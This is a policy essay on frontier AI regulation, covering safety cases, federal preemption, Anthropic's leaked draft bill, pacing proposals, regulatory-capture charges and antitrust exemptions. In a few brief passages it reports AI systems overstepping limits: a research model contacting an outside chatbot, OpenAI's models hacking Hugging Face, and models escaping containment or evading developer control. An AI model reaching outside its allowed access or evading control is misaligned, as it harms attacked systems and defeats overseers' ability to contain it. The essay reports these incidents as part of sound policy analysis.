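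The most capable models need proof that their safeguards work, and Buhl and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to provide it reliably. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model the company placed in its highest category of hacking ability, so it needed stronger safeguards. A challenger a year behind would have to prove its safeguards work later, and could copy whatever methods the leaders had published. It would lose this advantage if regulators expected every developer to match the best current safeguards, however weak its model.

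Requiring more evidence would cost challengers a larger share of their revenue. If new tests and a second independent argument added $10 million per model, a company releasing two models a year would pay another $20 million. That is 0.07% of the leader's revenue in the earlier example and 3.3% of the challenger's. Developers that frequently release improved versions would pay more often, unless they could reuse most of the previous safety case. Shared tests and templates would reduce the challengers' disadvantage, so a leader's willingness to share its own would be some evidence about its motives.

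Giving outside evaluators more access burdens leading developers and challengers in different ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that rigorous audits need deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish. A leader usually has more secrets to lose, while a challenger has fewer staff to answer questions and build a secure place for the evaluators to work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with four outside organizations, including METR. The pilot has a secure site, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" that Sam Altman had promised, which suggests that giving access is difficult even for a company with plenty of money.

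Challengers may also struggle to find an evaluator. METR counted twenty companies that had joined a set of international safety commitments since 2024. If each needed an outside evaluation every 120 days, as the Massachusetts bill would require of large developers, evaluators would have to complete about 60 a year. Four organizations already work at OpenAI alone. The largest companies could hire the best evaluators first, and a challenger that had to wait three months for one would lose more from the delay than from the fee. Governments could prevent this by training more evaluators or assigning them to companies.

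Limits on internal use restrict the leading developers most, because they have the strongest models and use them heavily in their own research. The models OpenAI's staff use can reach its source code and internal messages, and the company has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. After one research model found a way to contact an outside chatbot in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI has said the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

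If a law applied to every leading developer, none of them would risk pausing alone. It would still give followers time to catch up, because their weaker models would be exempt from the limits. A leader that wanted safety cases only as a barrier to entry would therefore ask for more tests and documents for each model and resist limits on how it uses its own models.

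## Whether AI incumbents' proposals would tighten or freeze the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal AI law in June 2026, and a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress leaked in October. The best clues to whether either company wants the rules tightened or frozen are the clauses on who can update the law after it passes, what would trigger an update, and whether states can go further.

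A company would ask for different clauses depending on its motive. To build a barrier to entry, it would want an agency that could keep adding requirements, as long as they cost challengers more than they cost the company. If it wanted certainty, it would accept strict rules but want them to change rarely and predictably. To minimize its costs, it would want weak rules that were hard to strengthen. If it sincerely feared a catastrophe, it would want rules that were updated as models advanced, even at its own expense.

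### OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI's blueprint asked Congress to override state laws on frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, found in its critique *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI had worked out this preemption far more fully than the danger thresholds, the methods of measuring risk or the institutions that would assess developers. OpenAI left much of the work on those other parts to policymakers.

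Federal preemption can displace state laws on the day a bill becomes law, but an agency might need two years to set thresholds, develop tests and approve assessors. Until it finished, developers would face weaker rules than they do now. Congress could prevent this by leaving state laws in force until the federal standards were ready. A company that mainly wanted a single set of rules could accept that delay, so OpenAI's response to such an amendment would be good evidence of its motives.

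The gaps in the blueprint may have an innocent explanation. Critics would have had a stronger complaint if OpenAI had written its own danger thresholds, and Schuett and colleagues had advised governments to begin with broad principles.

The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

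A time limit on preemption changes who benefits when Congress does nothing. If preemption is permanent, anyone who wants stricter rules has to get a new law through Congress, whereas if it expires after three years, the companies need a new law to stop the states from regaining their powers. Three years is still a long time in AI. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that models had taken only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

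Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the FRONTIER Act would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, and that these evaluators would be licensed and held to standards. It would override the California, New York and Illinois laws but leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety. The bill would therefore stop states from going further on catastrophic risk while giving the federal government some control over the quality of evaluations.

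### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test means that the framework, unlike California's law, would cover a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing.

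The spending test looks more like a barrier to entry than any other part of the framework. But a start-up with enough money to fall under the test might also build a dangerous model, and it could afford to comply.

Anthropic expected the rules to become stricter. It suggested that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach, then adapt it as models improved and evaluators gained experience. In the essay that accompanied the framework, Anthropic's chief executive wanted AI regulated like aviation for now, but he thought the most powerful systems might soon be more like nuclear materials and need more aggressive rules. He did not want to write those rules yet. He had learned from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy that requirements fixed in advance could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort while mattering very little, and could miss some of the biggest risks.

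Amodei pointed out that a company can change a voluntary policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law, which is a good argument for letting an agency revise the requirements. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. But he didn't say who would revise the requirements, and if Congress had to do it, they would change slowly.

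Anthropic said that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only on the safety matters it covered. Even a law that met this condition could freeze the rules. If Congress passed a strong law in 2026 and never updated it, states could not pass stricter rules on those matters in 2028, however much the models had improved.

### The leaked draft bill

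Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the bill represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies". However, the bill differs from the framework in several places, and it is usually weaker where it does.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the threshold came directly from California law but it was probably time to reconsider it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted much of Cimino's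 statement and objected to it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

California uses those figures to define which risks developers must write about and report. Its law gives the state no power to stop a model, so a high threshold doesn't prevent officials from acting. In Anthropic's draft, the same figures would determine whether the government could intervene.

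The word "imminent" could be an even bigger obstacle. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the attack had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage. But he worried that in six to twelve months, a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Officials who agreed with him would still have struggled to prove that the models behind the attack posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage.

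The draft also required outside evaluators to assess developers and their models periodically and to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim points out that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A developer racing its competitors will be tempted to hire a cheaper, faster evaluator if the resulting report still satisfies the law.

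Anthropic's framework had called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, and Amodei's June essay had proposed that the government authorize and inspect them. The draft left out this oversight, which would have made evaluations cheaper for challengers as well as for Anthropic. A company trying to keep challengers out would have wanted evaluators to need a license, preferably one that was hard to get.

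To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. This omission may matter less than it seems, since the department would have to prove a risk of catastrophe to get an order.

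Cimino compared the procedure to how officials handle urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz answered that even in workplace safety, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He thought a government facing a possibly irreversible disaster should be able to stop the model first and argue afterward.

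Amodei defended the court procedure in early December, in a post that 凤凰网 reprinted in translation. He argued that agencies with unlimited power to block a product don't have to follow a disciplined process and may approve things too easily, while agencies that must justify their decisions to a court tend to be more rigorous. This may be true of some agencies, but the FDA is at least a partial counterexample. It has broad power to keep a drug off the market, and in Carpenter's account it uses that power cautiously to protect its reputation. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to justify itself in court only if it wanted to block a model, and if it did nothing, the company could release the model.

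The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would have left in place state laws on matters such as child safety, as well as ordinary liability suits. It would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Stanciuc reports that it would have barred every other agency and official from doing so too. Cimino said that it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. It is unclear how courts would have reconciled those two positions. The question mattered to Anthropic because the government had used export controls against two of its models in June.

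The draft would probably also have displaced most of the Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic was supporting. Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state law on AI safety only with a very strong federal standard. Cimino also said some members of Congress would not support a bill that left states free to regulate. Those points explain why Anthropic might accept some preemption, but not why it would offer so much in exchange for evaluators who certify themselves.

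The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model. Hashim noted that with the states barred from acting, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Of all the proposals, this one would most clearly have frozen the rules.

Hashim also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good provisions on security and on handling models that escape containment or automate AI research. The security requirements could have burdened challengers, but they would also have been expensive for Anthropic, and stolen models are a real danger.

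### Anthropic's retreat

Within days, Cimino promised to revise the preemption language. He said Anthropic wanted states to keep an important role in areas such as evaluator standards and developers' ability to shut down their models.

In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for several mistakes. He wrote that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, that the text's preemption was too broad, and that he had not read it himself. Some congressional offices had asked to see the June framework in legislative language, and he had told his team to go ahead to show the company was serious. He described the result as one piece of a much longer process, which would also include the ideas on slowing AI development that Anthropic was still working out.

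This account is plausible, since a chief executive who spent weeks on SB 1047 would presumably have read a bill that he expected Congress to pass. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft when it leaked, or where the self-certifying evaluators came from, since they were not in the framework that the draft was supposed to translate. Amodei also maintained that Anthropic had always lobbied for exactly what it had published. That can't be quite right, because the draft departed from the published framework on evaluators.

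Amodei had already set out a different position on preemption in a November 30 essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed using a federal law to shield AI companies from lawsuits. A company that had followed every rule could still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care.

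Liability can tighten safety standards without new legislation. If most developers adopt a better safeguard, a court may decide that a careful company would have used it too. A company seeking certainty would instead want a promise that complying with the rules protects it from lawsuits, and a company minimizing its costs would want that even more. OpenAI backed some protection of this kind in Illinois.

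### Waiting periods that bind the leaders

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing AI progress in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits to the pace, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve AI, and would hold back models whose safety measures had not kept up with their capabilities.

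The limit on AI improving AI would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve its future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially without going back to Congress. This is the clearest power to tighten the rules that the companies' proposals would give a regulator. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal and estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

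How much the waiting period would set back a leader depends on how the law defines "significantly more capable". If the comparison is with the best model that any company already has, only the company in front has to wait. Suppose that company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor. By the time a 90-day wait ends, the competitor has an equally good model, which it can use for research immediately because it does not advance the frontier. The leader therefore loses its head start in using the new model for research.

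If the law instead compares each model with the same developer's previous one, both companies wait 90 days and the leader stays three months ahead. Anthropic's voluntary version covers only its models that advance the frontier, which suggests it has the first definition in mind, whereas a company trying to preserve its lead would ask for the second.

Leading developers could even profit from a wait that applied equally to all of them. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, and that some kinds of coordination would face legal difficulties without government support. Competitors who privately agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking antitrust law. A statute that slowed them all might benefit them, as in Langenfeld and Morris's model, where a rule that raised professionals' costs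 let them all earn more for a time. But the leaders would lose much of this benefit if followers not covered by the law kept improving.

Anthropic has also made some sacrifices that no law required. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

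In Lifland's model, this training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Both views could be right, since a delay can hurt a company commercially without improving safety much.

Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, called the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Six more generations of models would add only twelve weeks of delay in total. Investors did not seem worried. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or expected Congress to make competitors slow down too.

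### Comparing the motives

The table follows Anthropic's position from June to December 2026.

| Question | Framework and essay, June | Leaked draft, October | Amodei, November and December |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can the government block a model? | When it poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | When it poses an imminent risk above a fixed amount of harm | When it poses an unacceptable risk to the public, even if only the developer's staff would use it |
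| Who checks the evaluators? | Governments and industry set standards | Evaluators certify themselves | Government agencies do the testing or license others to do it |
| Who can tighten the rules? | "Policymakers", as models improve | Only Congress | An agency for the waiting period, and states in most areas |
| Can states go further? | Not where an equally strong federal law applies | Not on disclosure, evaluation or incident reports | Yes, in most areas |

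A wish to keep competitors out explains very little about these proposals. The leaked draft would have made compliance cheap, which helps challengers, and a waiting period would hold back the leader while others caught up. The best evidence for a barrier is the June framework's spending test and the draft's security provisions. Both have ordinary safety rationales, and Anthropic could have made either much more exclusive.

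The leaked draft fits well with a desire for certainty. It would have set fixed thresholds, created one national law and required the government to go through a court. Hashim thought it was clearly the work of a company protecting itself from an unpredictable government. A desire to minimize costs would explain most of the same clauses, but a company with only that aim would probably have left out the security provisions.

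Sincere concern explains the June framework and the November essay better than it explains the draft. The November proposals would let others tighten the rules on Anthropic, and the company has accepted some delays of its own. Amodei had also begun arguing for a slowdown before the draft leaked, so he did not invent the policy to answer his critics. Anthropic's position on preemption is harder to judge. It had set a high bar for preemption since 2024, but Amodei did not describe federal law as mainly a floor until after the draft had embarrassed the company.

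Anthropic may have several motives, and people within it may weigh them differently. Its lobbyists deal with members of Congress who insist on preemption, while Amodei writes essays about what the law ought to contain. That would explain how Anthropic could ask for a slowdown in September while circulating a bill that only Congress could update.

OpenAI's proposals are easier to explain as attempts to gain certainty or lower its costs than as attempts to keep out competitors. In its blueprint, OpenAI gave more attention to preempting state laws than to the duties that would replace them. It also opposed the outside evaluations in Massachusetts, which a company using regulation as a barrier would have had reason to support. OpenAI said such testing belongs with the federal government, and that reason may be sincere.

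Companies risk little by making these proposals while Congress is far from adopting them. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far to go on the bill most likely to move that year. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic's commitment to its proposals will face a more serious test if a bill with real duties and broad preemption comes close to passing.

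### What the companies would want from a safety-case duty

None of these texts would require a full safety case, although Amodei's fifth principle comes close. Under it, a developer that reached a certain level of capability would have to show that its safety and security had improved to match before it could train or deploy the model. Lifland would rather limit the computing that companies can use for AI research, and he warns that with today's methods of assessing risk, the government would have to make disputed judgments about which models to block. A well-staffed company would also find it harder to argue its way around a limit on computing than around a requirement for a convincing safety case.

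Anthropic would probably support a safety-case duty that grew stricter over time. Going by Amodei's essays, it would want licensed evaluators to review the safety case and would let states require more. It would probably resist letting officials reject a safety case without justifying the decision to a court. Amodei has promised to support or seek to amend state and federal bills according to how well they match his five principles, so a reversal would be embarrassing. Still, Anthropic's position on preemption and evaluators changed twice in six months. It is fairly likely to back a duty that can tighten, but much less certain to reject a weak federal ceiling if no other bill had a chance of passing.

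OpenAI would probably accept a duty close to its present practice of reviewing models at each stage, but it would want Congress to set the duty and stop states from adding to it. Its blueprint and its position in Massachusetts make this fairly safe to predict. It is harder to predict whether OpenAI would let a federal agency tighten the duty, because the blueprint left the thresholds to policymakers.

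There is less evidence about Google, with only two positions to judge from. Demis Hassabis's proposal suggests that Google would accept gradual tightening by an industry-funded body. Google also opposes the Massachusetts provisions, so it may want to keep the states out of AI regulation.

All three companies could reveal more about what they want in their responses to a bill that let a federal agency raise the standard for safety cases every year but barred states from setting their own. A company that only wanted to avoid conflicting state rules should be satisfied with that bill. If a company instead asked Congress to remove the agency's power to raise the standard but keep the ban on state rules, it would be asking for a freeze.

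## The regulatory capture charge against AI companies

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture disagree about what the companies want. Some think they want strict rules that would shut out competitors, and others think they want weak rules that would barely restrict them. A third group thinks the companies steer public attention toward the risks they would rather discuss.

### Heavy rules that shut out rivals

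David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to be President Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. His argument, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, has four steps:

1. Anthropic spreads fear of what AI might do.
2. The fear persuades the government to adopt strict rules.
3. Only Anthropic can easily comply with them.
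4. Anthropic no longer has to compete with start-ups or with open models, which anyone can download.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale have made similar accusations.

Anthropic warns loudly about AI, but it is hard to attribute all the fear to marketing after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. When the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, LeCun blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. LeCun may have been right about the cause. But if Anthropic planned to burden its rivals, the plan failed, because the restrictions hit Anthropic and then OpenAI, not their smaller competitors.

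Amodei answered the third step in an August 2026 post on X, writing that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller ones. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had objected to a lower threshold in SB 1047. He also wanted the government to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones.

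The exemptions for start-ups are real, and a bipartisan federal draft also includes one by covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Amodei's claim is less convincing for a challenger that has just crossed such a threshold, because many of its compliance costs would be as high as a leader's. Lighter tests for weaker models would reduce that disadvantage.

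Sacks and LeCun have a better case on open models. Amodei supports testing them as they approach the frontier, and a strict test could keep the best ones off the market. He says he wants rules that leave room for open models and address their particular risks. So far the federal government has done less than he wants. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the administration had left open models out of its testing framework.

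Kahn replies to Sacks that regulated industries can still be competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. This shows that safety rules need not end competition, but a frontier AI company costs far more to start than a restaurant, so the comparison doesn't show how many AI developers would survive.

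The accusers have interests too. Sacks and Lonsdale invest in technology companies. When LeCun began warning of capture, he worked for Meta, which released open models, and he has since started his own AI company. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, doubted the sincerity of some accusations for this reason, citing LeCun and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. The Trump administration has a different reason to attack Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the feud to Anthropic's insistence on safeguards for military uses of Claude. The accusation could still be true despite these motives, as could Anthropic's warnings despite its commercial interests.

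### Weak rules that protect the companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticized large technology companies, makes nearly the opposite accusation. In 2025 it and other advocacy groups said Big Tech interests had written the White House's AI plan, and they published an alternative. Some AI safety groups make a similar argument when a legislature drops an audit requirement or a company drafts a mild federal law.

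Critics argue that AI companies act out of ordinary self-interest. Safety rules cost the companies money and delay their products, and they can pay for more lobbyists than the people who want the rules. Legislators give in to the lobbying, and the public gets less protection than it would otherwise have had.

Most of the charge is easy to support. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and both California and New York removed audit requirements from their bills. Harm to the public is harder to establish, because it depends on what the stronger rule would have done. If Newsom was right that SB 1047 might create a false sense of security, the companies' lobbying against it may have done no harm.

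AI Now and the safety groups don't sell AI, so they have less money at stake than Sacks or LeCun. But they depend on donors, and when they lose a vote, blaming capture is more comfortable than reconsidering the bill.

The accusation that leading AI companies want to burden rivals and the accusation that they want to be left alone predict opposite lobbying. If a legislature proposed that every large developer pay for an outside evaluation, the first motive would lead these companies to support the proposal and the second to oppose it. Anthropic supported such a proposal in Massachusetts, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. Critics who treat support as a plot against competitors and opposition as a plot against the public will conclude that a company is seeking capture whichever position it takes.

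A company can still want strict rules on one subject and weak rules on another. It might ask for tight limits on open models, which it doesn't make, and resist limits on how its own staff use AI. To test either accusation, a critic therefore has to look at particular clauses and predict which ones the company would want if the accusation were true.

### Choosing which risks to discuss

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that talk of threats to human existence was again pushing aside dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. The story, which ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), adds surveillance and the environmental effects of data centers to the subjects the companies might prefer to avoid. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking investment at the time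 and wanted to look like cautious market leaders.

This accusation assumes that legislators can deal with only a few risks at once, that the companies influence which risks legislators choose, and that rules on the neglected risks would cost the companies more. It is harder to test than the other two because it is compatible with lobbying for either strict or weak rules, provided that they concern distant dangers.

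The charge that talk of catastrophe displaces other subjects fits some companies and subjects better than others. Anthropic's dispute with the government began over military uses of AI, so it is hard to argue that the company was hiding that subject. The ABC News article also lists uncontrolled hacking as a displaced subject, but Amodei used the attack on Hugging Face to argue for a slowdown. Data centers are a better example, since neither company's federal proposal is mainly about them.

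Companies can also steer attention away from safety altogether. Some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies warned legislators about losing an AI race with China. One of them, Shoker, complained that the focus on generated text and images left police, military and surveillance uses unexamined. She now studies risk and security at the University of California, Berkeley, so she would benefit from more attention to her subject, but she also knows it better than most people.

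### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and four were with people at European organizations. The researchers approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

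Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them were skeptical. One said AI companies were not trying to build barriers because they had yet to succeed commercially. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

The first reason is out of date now that Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a quarter, and the second does not apply to challengers that train good models cheaply.

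In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as an important means of influence. For example, a company might publish a voluntary safety policy that legislators then use as their starting point. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in 9. These counts reflect what the experts considered important and don't measure how often these methods changed a law.

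Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They named 14 goals for regulation, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and protecting privacy. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a clear account of the public interest, and these experts would have struggled to agree on one.

The former congressional staffer's explanation combines the first two accusations. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids further spending while its competitors have to catch up. The explanation fits the disclosure laws of 2025 fairly well, although those laws apply to few competitors.

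Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article and marked which of 27 mechanisms it reported, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology. They also recorded arguments that, in their view, served to justify capture. The two researchers chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their final count was 249 instances. The most common argument, "regulation stifles innovation", appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

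The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from stories they had collected themselves, and found the other 75 by systematically searching for Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

| Share of articles reporting | Researchers' own collection | Reuters search |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
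| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Appeals to competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

Lobbying appears in ten of the 25 stories the researchers had collected and in only two of the 75 from Reuters. Their own collection has the same selection problem as the famous cases of meat, coal and toys. The Reuters figure may be too low, because most lobbying is never reported.

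Both studies support the accusation that companies want weak rules more than they support Sacks's version. But Birhane and colleagues counted lobbying without distinguishing between requests for stricter and looser rules, so they could easily have missed a company seeking rules that would burden its rivals. Their Reuters sample also ends in March 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic made their federal proposals. Some of their mechanisms, such as breaking copyright law, are misconduct but not necessarily capture. They acknowledge that the study does not measure how much capture occurs.

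Sacks argues that an AI agency would create long approval queues and handicap the United States against China. Birhane and colleagues would probably code these arguments as red tape and national interest, so under their scheme he is accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture while using the language of capture himself.

### Who sets the federal thresholds

In July 2026 the website TechTimes reported that five companies were helping to design the thresholds that determine which AI models the federal government reviews before release. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear*, which relays the report, names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It objects that these companies are designing a system that their existing models have already passed through.

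The text of the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), supports only part of this. It tells federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

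Developers have a formal role in designing the voluntary framework around that threshold. The framework covers how a company finds out whether its model qualifies, how the government gets up to 30 days of early access, and how the two sides choose "trusted partners" to use the model before others. The order gives companies no formal say over the threshold itself, but officials may have asked for their advice, since the companies know their models best. Enterprise DNA's account needs some caution because it describes the review as mandatory, although the order rules out using the review to create a licensing requirement.

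Outsiders can't check how much the companies influenced the White House framework for testing AI models. The White House finalized it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. There are good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret, but they don't apply to the deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners or the names of the companies that commented.

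A capability threshold could favor the leading companies even if they had no part in choosing it. Suppose officials set it at the level of models the leaders have already released. A challenger that reaches the same level a year later would have to submit its model for review and perhaps wait 30 days, although customers could already buy something equally dangerous. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would spare the challenger, but it might let dangerous models out without review. Any company that advised officials on this choice had a stake in it.

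Companies may have little choice about measures described as voluntary. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave in to government pressure and limited its GPT-5.6 release in June, but said such control should not become the long-term default.

### An antitrust exemption for safety cooperation

AI companies have also asked for permission to cooperate, because their lawyers worry that antitrust law could forbid an agreement to delay a dangerous model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had called for official guidance on the question.

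The U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit a release, according to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the delay. The bill's sponsors include Obernolte and Trahan, who also wrote the FRONTIER Act. Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced a Senate version. In announcing the bill on July 23, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) emphasized another part of the bill, sharing information about security threats, especially foreign attempts to copy American models.

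An earlier version of the exemption, in an amendment filed with the U.S. House (2026) in June, included safeguards against abuse. A company facing an antitrust suit would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for the permitted safety purpose. The exemption would not cover price-fixing, dividing up customers, boycotts or exchanges of information about prices and costs.

The idea became much more controversial on September 12, when Amodei called for companies to coordinate a slowdown and asked the government to make that legally possible. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to give customers less for their money,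 but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption is now part of the case (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both regulation and antitrust exemptions. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). The Trump administration's criticism was harsher, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request a ruse and argues for a different structure for safety talks.

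A slowdown would give challengers time to catch up, so "moat-digging" is a poor description of it. The greater danger is a cartel in which the leading companies profit from slowing down together, especially if challengers had to join the agreement or could not get the computing power to catch up. Officials could refuse to let an agreement bind companies that are well behind the frontier, and the bill's ban on boycotts helps with access to computing power.

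Some of the support comes from outside the companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that usually opposes regulation, asked the antitrust agencies in May to protect cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. According to an article in Just Security, legal uncertainty may discourage small start-ups more than large companies, because start-ups have less money for lawyers. A narrow exemption for sharing safety research could therefore help challengers.

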